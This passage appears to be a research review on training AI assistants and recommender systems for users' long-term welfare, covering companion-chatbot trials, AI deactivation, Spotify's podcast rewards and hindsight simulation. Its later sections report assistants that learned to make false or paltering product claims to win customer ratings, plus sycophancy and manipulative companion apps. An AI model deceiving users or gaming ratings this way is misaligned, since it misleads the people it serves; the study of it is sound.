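The trial assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses for 5 to 10 minutes of conversation every weekday for four weeks. It also randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters or politics, and gave some of the models a memory of earlier conversations. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking models and grown to like the relationship-avoiding ones. They rated both about equally helpful throughout.

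Ratings from a first conversation, the kind developers usually train on, therefore overstated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. However, the warmer models were still ahead after a month.

Participants grew more attached to the AI as they enjoyed it less. Relationship-seeking models left people sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and the difference widened from week to week. They also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6 points. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of an avoiding one, one more person would fit this pattern. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on trends drawn from a few weekly answers per person.

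The month of use had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health, covering depression, anxiety and well-being, and another for social health, covering loneliness and social ties. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health and 0.04 SD in social health, neither statistically significant. The intervals around these figures rule out effects larger than about 0.1 SD in either direction. People assigned to personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 SD.

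Both engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5). The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on this trait and found that scores were rising, with the typical 2025 model at about 0.28. A developer who adjusted relationship-seeking to maximise engagement would end up near the dose that produces the most attachment, with no gain in users' health.

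Participants came back because the trial required it, so the results don't show whether growing attachment would lead people to come back by choice. They also spent only a few minutes a day with an assigned partner, which is mild exposure compared with the habits of people who seek out companions.

### Heavy use and loneliness

The amount of use might predict benefit even if warmth doesn't. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

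People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This was the most widely reported result, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so most people did little more than the trial asked, and the heavy users were an unusual minority.

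The effects of the assigned conditions were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people whose chatbot used a voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than those who used text, and people given personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own. People spent the most time with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so the version with the most use didn't have the worst outcomes. However, the loneliness comparisons adjust for time spent, and the voices changed how long people talked, so the comparisons don't give the full effect of having a voice. Loneliness fell slightly overall during the month, but every group had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the reason.

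In December 2026 Anthropic published a study of about 2,000 Claude users, which found that how people used AI was more closely related to their well-being than how much they used it. The users chose how they used it, so the study can't show that the kind of use affected their well-being. Someone whose life is going well may ask Claude for help with a travel plan, while someone whose marriage is ending may ask about divorce. Their well-being would differ even if Claude had no effect on either of them. To find out whether the kind of use matters, researchers would have to assign it, as Fang and Kirk did with topics. In their trials, the topic made little difference.

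### Two weeks without AI

Taking the assistant away tests the effect of use more directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84% of participants.

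Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more social support (0.10 SD) and more frequent meetings in person (0.18 SD), but didn't work longer hours. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned replacing AI with people, while 42% described little or no change in the person's social life.

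Emotional state and broader well-being didn't change. Two weeks after the experiment, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered again, and it isn't clear why the difference lasted. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The study's main weakness is unequal dropout. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the 14-day group answered the survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did. If the less lonely members of the one-day group were more likely to drop out, the benefit would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the answers to account for dropout, but this corrects only for differences they had measured. Participants also knew what they had given up, and those who gave it up for longer could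 earn $80 instead of about $6, which may have influenced their answers.

If the effect is real, it is hard to see from inside a conversation. ChatGPT may have given a good recipe, and the user may have been right to rate it highly, but the user then didn't phone a parent. Neither ratings of individual replies nor time spent would capture this loss. People with older accounts benefited more from the break, but the time people normally spent each day made no difference to how much they benefited.

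### Relief from loneliness

Other studies found that talking to an AI reduces loneliness, at least for a while. Before writing *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, which tested how apps keep people from leaving, De Freitas and colleagues found benefits in the same kind of product. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos or doing nothing didn't help. Another of their experiments found a reduction over a week. The main reason appeared to be that users felt heard, and people underestimated how much the conversation would help them.

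These results are compatible with the longer trials, because relief after a conversation is different from being less lonely a month later. The benefit also depends on what the companion replaces. A chat may help someone who would otherwise have watched videos alone, but leave someone who would otherwise have called a friend worse off. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. However, participants had briefly met their human partners beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

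An app built for well-being can produce lasting gains, but the known gains are very small. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several universities of Flourish, the app that used no manipulative farewells in De Freitas's audit. Compared with the control group, students given the app became less lonely and felt they belonged more, with standardised coefficients of −0.03 and 0.04. The trial counted everyone assigned to the app, including those who hardly opened it, so regular users may have gained more.

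The evidence covering a full year is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with people. The study can't show whether the app caused the decline, because nobody was assigned to use a companion and 63% of the sample was missing from the second survey, though the researchers corrected statistically for who returned.

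### Which outcomes could train a model

The table sets out the main later outcomes in the randomised trials. Negative figures mean that the first group scored lower.

| Trial | Groups compared | Later outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice, hobby chat | Well-being after 2–3 weeks | None detected |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral | Social satisfaction over 3 weeks | −0.20 SD |
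| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking, avoiding | Emotional and social health after 4 weeks | None detected |
| Kirk and colleagues | Personal topics, politics | Emotional health after 4 weeks | −0.06 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI, one day | Loneliness over 2 weeks | −0.10 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI, one day | Emotional state over 2 weeks | None detected |

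People's answers to narrow questions about their social lives showed differences that their general well-being scores mostly did not. This is plausible because an assistant can replace a conversation with a friend within days, while general well-being also depends on health, money and work. A developer choosing a later outcome to measure would do better to start with loneliness or social satisfaction than with happiness.

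Such a measure could help developers choose between two versions of an assistant. By the standard formula, detecting a difference of 0.2 SD four times out of five requires about 390 survey answers per version, and detecting 0.1 SD requires about 1,570. If only one user in twenty answers, the developer would have to invite about 31,000 people to try each version to detect the smaller difference. That is a small A/B test for a service with millions of users, but it would have to run for several weeks instead of one, and the developer would need to check whether unhappy users were dropping out of one group faster than the other.

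Using the same survey to reward individual replies would be far harder. With a difference of 0.1 SD, the version someone used explains about 0.25% of the variation in loneliness between users, and everything else in their lives explains the rest. The developer would then have to divide that small effect among perhaps a hundred replies, which is a severe credit assignment problem. A more practical approach, based on Kirk and colleagues' method, is to vary one trait, such as warmth, across a few settings in a large trial, follow users for a month, and fix the trait at the setting with the best results. The developer then doesn't need to know which reply mattered.

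The timing of the question also matters, because a reward for feeling less lonely straight after a chat would favour a companion that gives quick relief, even if it leaves the user with fewer friends.

Regret is easier to trace to a particular reply, as when a user returns to say that a message Claude wrote ruined a friendship. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values, often with regret, in 0.018% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 18,000 such cases daily. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more than twice as common, at 0.048%, and most of those users expressed no regret. Training on regret could therefore teach an assistant to stop writing break-up messages for users without teaching it to stop confirming false beliefs, such as that their neighbours are spying on them.

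## Podcast recommendations at Spotify: learning from months of listening

Tracing a change in someone's life back to a single reply takes far more data than most developers have. Spotify had a similar problem with podcasts, and it now trains its recommender system on what people listen to in the two months after a recommendation. Recommender systems choose which items from a large catalogue to show each user. Companies usually train them to predict an immediate response, such as a click, and to show the items with the highest predictions.

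*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) models a listener's whole time with Spotify as one reinforcement learning (RL) episode. The user gets many recommendations a day from when they join until they leave. What they play depends on their tastes, the situation, chance and what they have heard before, so a recommendation in March can affect listening in May. The goal is to maximise a total over the whole episode, such as the number of days on which the user listens to something.

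### Why one recommendation is hard to value

Optimising that total directly has three problems, and the worst is measurement. In one of the researchers' examples, users get 30 recommendations a day for an average of 60 days, and one show is slightly better than the rest. A system that learns only from how long people play the recommended show needs about 30,000 similar users to identify the better one reliably. A system that learns from users' total listening needs more than 50 million, because the total includes the random variation from all 1,800 recommendations.

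Attribution is another case of the credit assignment problem. Someone who still plays a show after 60 days may have formed the habit because of the first recommendation, later reminders or a playlist they heard beforehand. Coordination is difficult because separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each optimises for its own immediate results.

To deal with attribution and coordination, Maystre and colleagues improve one slot in the app at a time and assume everything else stays the same. The value of a recommendation then includes the effect of any reminders the app would normally give later.

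The researchers reduce the noise by making some strong assumptions. They assume that a user's total listening is the sum of their listening to each show, and that recommending a show affects future listening to that show only, so they can ignore everything else the user plays. They also assume that once someone has tried a show, it doesn't matter how they found it. This lets the researchers learn from everyone who discovered the show anywhere in the app, not only in one slot.

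Recommendations probably affect other listening, as the researchers acknowledge. A new podcast can displace an old one or lead the user to similar shows, and a bad suggestion can make them close the app.

### The value of a first listen

For a show the user has never played, the assumptions lead to a short formula:

value = P(user tries the show when it is recommended) × (1 + expected return days)

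Return days are the days on which the user plays the show again in the 59 days after discovering it. The 1 stands for the day of discovery. Spotify already had a model that predicted first listens. To predict return days, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each show, using data from users who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier.

Two invented shows illustrate the difference from counting clicks:

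| | Celebrity interviews | History series |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a first listen | 10% | 5% |
| Expected return days | 2 | 9 |
| Value | 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 |

After 1,000 recommendations each, the interviews would have 100 new listeners and 300 days of listening, and the history series would have 50 new listeners and 500 days. A system trained on clicks would choose the interviews. First listens still matter in the formula, because the history series would rank below the interviews if fewer than 3% of people tried it.

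The formula assumes that the user wouldn't have found the show otherwise. For a familiar show, the researchers replace both factors with differences:

value = (chance of listening today with the recommendation − chance without it) × (expected listening days if the user listens today − expected days if not)

If someone already plays a show most mornings, a recommendation might raise the chance of listening today from 0.90 to 0.92, and listening today might add 1.5 days to the expected total. The recommendation then adds only 0.03 expected days (0.02 × 1.5), although a system that counted plays would give it a 92% success rate. The researchers examined this version on past data but had not tested it on users.

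### What happened when Spotify used it

The first A/B test of the method for new shows used a banner on the home screen in 12 markets. Each user got one recommendation, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. For 63% of users, the methods being tested selected different shows. Among these users, the long-term method produced fewer first listens than the click-based one, but 32% more days and 81% more minutes of listening to the recommended show. The predictions of return days were based on data from people who had found the shows all over the app, and they closely matched what happened. This supports the assumption that it doesn't matter how someone discovers a show.

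The 81% figure doesn't account for any listening that the recommended show displaced, so a second test gives a better idea of the overall effect. For nine weeks, the researchers reordered a row of suggested podcasts on the home screen, drawn from tens of thousands of shows. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than with the click-based order. The number of users who found a lasting favourite, meaning a show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours, rose by 5.4%.

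A 1.7% increase from reordering one row is substantial. Lost listening to other podcasts has already been subtracted from that figure, but not time the new favourites may have taken from music, reading or sleep. The gain took weeks to build up, so a one-week test like Meta's would have underestimated it.

### Using early listening as a surrogate

Waiting 60 days for results is a serious problem for new podcasts. Until a show had been out that long, the system gave it a default value, regardless of how many of its first listeners were coming back.

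Medical researchers deal with similar delays by using a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. A trial of a heart drug might measure cholesterol instead of waiting for heart disease to develop. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) used early podcast listening as a surrogate for the 60-day total. Its model learned from older shows how the two are related. It then estimated the total for each new show, along with the uncertainty, and updated the estimate with each day's listening. The estimates were fairly accurate after ten days.

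In simulations based on real listening records, a system that learned only from a simpler surrogate, whether people returned to a show the day after discovering it, made poor choices throughout. The system that used every day's listening did almost as well as an imaginary one that knew the 60-day result immediately. But without the records from older shows, using the early days was no better than waiting for the full 60.

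Spotify compared this method with the 2023 one in a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, each recommendation led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days, partly because people were nearly 30% more likely to try the recommended show. Across all shows, days of listening per recommendation rose by 7%, while first listens fell slightly. Spotify has since adopted the method for podcast recommendations worldwide.

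### Pinterest and Google choose other signals

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has searched more widely for surrogates. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the site at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them used it at least three days a week for the next two weeks, and the researchers looked for behaviour that preceded this increase. After adjusting for how many images people had seen, they found that saving images and exploring related ones predicted the increase, while light browsing across many topics predicted a lower chance of it.

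Even with all the candidate signals, the model's accuracy was modest. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The data can't show that saving an image causes people to return, so the team tested its chosen signals in A/B experiments. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots later in the session raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%.

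A surrogate can fail for some users while the average improves. With another reward, the team penalised recommendations that people opened and closed within a second without doing anything further. Overall results on the home feed improved, but less active users began to use the site less. The team shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and activity then rose in both groups. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a second Pinterest system, which uses return visits to saved content as its signal. It improved retention in an experiment with 24 million users.

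In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Google added users' own ratings to the reward for a recommendation system. The system runs on a large platform that surveys users, asking them to rate items they recently watched or read on a scale of one to five. People who had finished the same proportion of an item often gave very different ratings, so viewing alone was a poor guide to satisfaction. But only about 2% of people answer the surveys, so most of the training data has no ratings. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict whether each user would have rated each item four or five, which they counted as satisfying.

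They multiplied the engagement reward by this predicted probability, and set the reward to zero if the probability was 0.75 or lower. For example, a hypothetical 30-minute video with a 0.6 chance of satisfying the viewer would score 18 by multiplication alone, ahead of a 20-minute video with a 0.8 chance, which would score 16. With the cut-off, the longer video would score zero. In live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying viewing but didn't significantly increase satisfying viewing, and the cut-off worked better.

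Over more than a month, five-star ratings rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Dislikes also fell by 1.11%, although the reward didn't include them. This is evidence that a developer can extend rare survey answers to a whole training set. However, users answer the survey about something they have just seen, so it measures only short-term outcomes. Because the reward includes engagement as a multiplier, it is also zero for any item that people don't spend time on.

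### Coming back and being better off

Spotify and Pinterest looked further ahead, but they still measured how much people used the product. Pinterest judged its rewards by sessions, time spent and active users. People can keep using a product for a long time without their lives going better because of it. For podcasts, long-term retention and benefit probably overlap a good deal, since people listen mainly for enjoyment and seldom stay with a show they dislike for two months. Even so, returning every morning to a news podcast that makes someone anxious counts the same as returning to one that helps them relax.

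A survey by Meta suggests that whether people return to a platform and whether they benefit from it can be quite separate. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked some users how likely they were to return for more posts like a video they had just been shown, and asked others whether the video had been worth their time. Adding answers to the first question to a model that already used people's behaviour raised its accuracy in predicting next-day return from 78% to 83%, while adding answers to the second left it at 78%. A developer who picks surrogates by how well they predict return would therefore discard the question that comes closer to asking about benefit. The paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value", but the researchers acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day experiment can't establish longer-term effects on value.

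Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, offer an explanation. In their model, each option has some enrichment, the value a person gets from it, and some temptation, its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest score:

score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Suppose a student has an exam tomorrow and λ is 0.4. Studying has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 1, so it scores 3.8. A comedy clip has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9, so it scores 6.2. The student will watch the clip if the platform recommends it, for an enrichment of 2, and will otherwise study, for an enrichment of 8. A system rewarded for return visits can't learn to recommend nothing, however long its horizon, because it counts the evening of study as a lost session.

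Anwar and colleagues propose estimating enrichment from ratings. They assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. Their method did well in simulations and on a public set of film ratings, but they did not test it on a live service. The assumption is less safe for AI assistants, because people have rated flattering replies highly even when the flattery did them no good.

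*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) offers a more optimistic view of retention. It shows mathematically that maximising engagement can leave users much worse off, but that a platform that puts great weight on the long term can come close to the best possible result for both users and engagement by mixing niche items with popular ones and learning from people's choices what each of them likes. OpenAI makes a related argument that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more for them. Both arguments hold only to the extent that people's choices reflect what is good for them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models impulsive use, in which people sometimes continue a session after they have stopped getting anything out of it, and the extra use misleads the platform.

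*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much recommendations add to viewing but makes no precise claim about viewers' welfare.

### From a catalogue to open-ended replies

Developers of assistants could borrow three parts of Spotify's method. They could measure a narrow outcome that a conversation plausibly affects, such as whether a job applicant got an interview, instead of the user's life as a whole. They could train the assistant on early signs, such as whether the applicant sent the cover letter, once they have checked that these signs predicted interviews in past cases. They could also subtract what would probably have happened without the assistant, as Spotify's formula does for familiar shows.

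Return days would be a bad target for many uses of an assistant. A student who asks for help with the same kind of equation every week adds more return days than one who learns to solve it and stops asking. Spotify's method also assumes that a recommendation affects only the show it recommends. A similar assumption would be unsafe for an assistant, because a conversation can replace a call to a friend, and that effect may matter more than anything in the conversation.

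The catalogue is the hardest part of Spotify's approach to transfer to an AI assistant. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used for their simulations, the typical show had about 5,800 listeners, so the researchers could average their later behaviour. An assistant's comments on one person's cover letter usually have one reader. A developer could sort replies into a few kinds, such as those that praise the letter and those that suggest rewriting it, and compare how users fare after each kind. But two replies that both suggest a rewrite can differ greatly in quality, and the average would not show that difference.

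The alternative is to train a model to predict the outcome from the text of the reply, but this makes reward hacking possible. Spotify's system can overrate a show, but it can only choose among existing podcasts, and the mistake shows up in the listening data within 60 days. An assistant trained with RL can write new replies that exploit the prediction model's errors, and there would be no data from earlier readers to show that those replies don't work.

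## Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation: rating advice after its consequences

A developer who can't collect enough real outcomes can try simulating them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model plays out what a user does with the assistant's advice and an evaluator rates the advice after seeing the result. The researchers tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims about products, and its customers gave it nearly perfect ratings while buying things that didn't meet their needs. Training with hindsight lowered the ratings but led to better purchases.

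### How advice can influence its own rating

When someone rates advice right after reading it, they have to guess how it will turn out, and much of what they know comes from the assistant. The assistant can therefore raise its rating by giving better advice or by making the reader expect a better result, and ordinary training rewards both.

In one of the paper's examples, a shop sells three televisions for $1,807, $1,475 and $953. The customer wants the cheapest one that can play 3D movies. Only the assistant can see the product details, which confirm the feature for the two more expensive models but don't specify it for the cheapest. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said all three could play 3D movies, and the customer bought the cheapest. The assistant trained with hindsight said the feature wasn't specified for the cheapest model and recommended the $1,475 one, which the customer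 bought.

A made-up example shows why immediate ratings favour the false claim. Suppose the customer can afford only the cheapest television, and there is a 30% chance that it plays 3D movies. Buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it plays them and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. A customer who is told that it plays 3D movies is 95% sure that it does, and buys it.

| The assistant's answer | Customer's decision | Value the customer expects | True expected value |
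|---|---|---|---|
| It plays 3D movies | Buys | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| The details don't specify | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |

The paper calls the value the customer expects the foresight value. In its notation, z is the user's internal state after the conversation, including their beliefs, and s is the state of the world, including what the television can do. EU(s, z) is the user's expected utility over the next N steps if the world is in state s and they act on z. The two values differ only in where s comes from:

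foresight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

expected hindsight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from a world model, P^W

In both formulas, the conversation changes z and therefore what the user decides. In the foresight value, it also changes the world the user imagines. The expected hindsight value avoids this second effect if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The false claim can still persuade the customer to buy the television, but the world model's estimate stays at a 30% chance that the television has the feature.

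Other work supports parts of this diagnosis. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will probably continue. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised training, fine-tuning on people's preferences made models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People's later judgements again favoured both traits.

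Rating advice in hindsight rewards good decisions, which isn't quite the same as rewarding honesty. If the television had a 70% chance of playing 3D movies, falsely claiming to be certain that it could would have an expected value of 0.40, and would on average be rated higher in hindsight than an answer that discouraged the customer from buying it.

### How much hindsight the theory requires

Liang and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, the evaluator rates the conversation before anything else happens (N = 0). With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns some of the outcome, such as whether the product they bought has the feature they needed. With oracle hindsight, they get full information, including facts about the products they didn't buy.

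The paper's theoretical result concerns how far ahead the evaluator must see. Let ΔU be the true difference in utility between using two assistants, and ΔU_N the difference after N steps. Then

|ΔU_N − ΔU| ≤ γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

This requires the reward at each step to stay between r_min and r_max, and the discount factor γ to be below 1. The upper bound on the error then shrinks exponentially as N grows. A second result also assumes that the evaluator chooses between two outcomes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With enough hindsight, this evaluator's choices get arbitrarily close to those of someone who could see the whole future.

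The discount factor determines how much hindsight is enough. Suppose each step is a day and the daily reward is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10, and 30 days of hindsight leave an error of at most 0.38. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100, and the error after 30 days can be as high as 73. A customer learns most of what matters about a television soon after unpacking it, but advice about a career or a friendship can take much longer to judge.

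The limit covers only the error from stopping early, not mistakes in the simulated outcomes. The paper addresses those mistakes separately, arguing that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate errors that don't depend on what it says.

### From a conversation to a training example

In the shopping experiments, Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, and the assistants were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers produced each training example in four steps:

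1. The simulated customer asks a shop's assistant about three products. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and can't see which products meet it.
2. The customer reasons about the conversation and chooses one of the three products or buys nothing.
3. The system shows the customer the outcome, for instance that the television they bought has only 4K resolution. For immediate feedback, it skips this step.
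4. The customer compares the service with that of a second shop and picks the more satisfactory one.

The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each assistant and used 10,000 for training, with either PPO or DPO. Generating the comparisons through simulation took more than two days, and fine-tuning took one or two.

A single outcome can also be misleading. In the invented example, 30% of the customers who believed the false claim would find that their television did play 3D movies, and they might prefer the shop that made the claim. Training has to average over many customers for the other 70% to outweigh them.

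### Results with simulated customers

The researchers measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored 1 unless the customer cared about price, in which case the score was the cheapest suitable product's price divided by the price paid.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. All the figures come from the first version of the paper, in which Liang and colleagues tested only the shopping task.

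| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that counted as lacking the feature they needed. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because it kept generating new replies and reinforcing the ones the reward model scored highly.

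Hindsight made utility positive but lowered satisfaction. With PPO, partial hindsight reduced the average rating from about 4.9 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale. An assistant that admits a shop has nothing suitable will disappoint some customers, so a company would have to accept lower ratings to get the better outcomes.

Oracle hindsight was only slightly better than partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues conclude that the main problem was customers' wrong predictions rather than their limited view of the products. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because partial hindsight already told customers whether their own purchase was suitable, which was the most important fact they lacked.

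Information about the other products can still matter. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had suitable models at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight said only the $950 one met the requirement. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81. Partial hindsight would confirm that the racks were adjustable but would not reveal the cheaper model.

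In the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues added two advice tasks, recommending restaurants and helping users choose online courses. Across the three tasks, training on hindsight feedback worked substantially better than training on immediate feedback, with both PPO and DPO.

The effects also carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, the shopping assistants trained with hindsight were more accurate than the original models, while those trained on immediate feedback were less accurate. The 2026 version reports that hindsight training also did better on HaluEval and TrustLLM, which test for invented information and for trustworthiness more broadly. These tests measure truthfulness, which is easier to check than whether a model's advice helps people in other areas.

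### A test with 200 people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with simulated customers and DPO, on 200 Americans recruited online. Each participant received a shopping scenario with a set requirement, could ask about the feature or the price, and saw replies that the assistant had written in advance. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

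| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, but afterwards they rated the assistant trained with hindsight about one point higher. The differences in later rating and in utility were both about 0.8 SD, much larger than the 0.1 to 0.2 SD effects in the trials of loneliness and social satisfaction. This gap is plausible because a false claim about a product directly affects whether someone buys the right one, while loneliness has many other causes.

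The study used only 10 of the 1,200 test scenarios. The assistant trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of them, and the one trained on simulated hindsight gave none, so the results depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers drew. Participants also learned the outcome within minutes and weren't spending their own money on something they needed. The experiment is good evidence that simulated hindsight can improve real people's choices in this kind of shop, but it doesn't show how people would fare over weeks of using the assistant.

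The study also gave new information only to participants who bought something, so someone whom the assistant had wrongly talked out of buying a suitable product wouldn't know to lower their rating. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to be too discouraging. Williams and colleagues saw a similar problem when their filtered booking assistant talked users out of going. Showing evaluators what they missed would help, which is a reason to use oracle hindsight even though it added little to average utility.

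### What immediate feedback did to truthfulness

A model that makes false claims after training may no longer represent the facts correctly, or it may still do so but misstate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *Machine Bullshit*, using the assistants from the shopping experiments. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth.

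The researchers took the cheapest product in each of the 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of its details. The product had the feature the customer wanted in the first version and lacked it in the second, and the third didn't specify whether it had the feature. The table shows how often the assistant claimed the product had the feature, before and after training on immediate feedback.

| What the details stated | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
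|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, both models usually described the feature as present, regardless of the details provided. Llama-3-8B correctly described an unspecified feature as unknown in 62.3% of cases before training, but in only 9.7% afterward.

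To estimate what the model "believed", the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability p it gave to the product having it. They compared p with the model's claim to the customer, y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y

The index is near 1 when the model's claims are mostly unrelated to its beliefs, and near 0 when they closely follow its beliefs or consistently contradict them, as a systematic liar's would. Training on immediate feedback raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model mostly kept its knowledge of the facts but became less committed to reporting them. The probabilities measure belief only indirectly, but the finding is consistent with the training, which rewarded the model based on what it told the customer.

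Some replies used true statements to create a false impression, which is called paltering. An example is advertising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. The researchers used another model, o3-mini, to detect paltering. In a regression that accounted for three other kinds of misleading language, paltering reduced the customer's utility by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. Checking replies for factual errors would miss paltering, but a customer who sees the outcome can give the reply a low rating without working out how it misled them.

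Identifying such language is partly subjective. In the researchers' checks, people agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, although o3-mini matched the majority in 70–90% of cases. The increases were also much smaller outside the shop. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, each of the four kinds of misleading language became roughly 8–10% more frequent.

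The training was also an extreme case, because the assistants learned only from simulated customers' satisfaction, without the other rewards commercial developers add. Evidence that ordinary human feedback has the same effect is disputed. Wen and colleagues reported that this feedback taught models to mislead evaluators, but a review of their code and experiments, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), questions a significant portion of those findings.

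### Errors in the simulator

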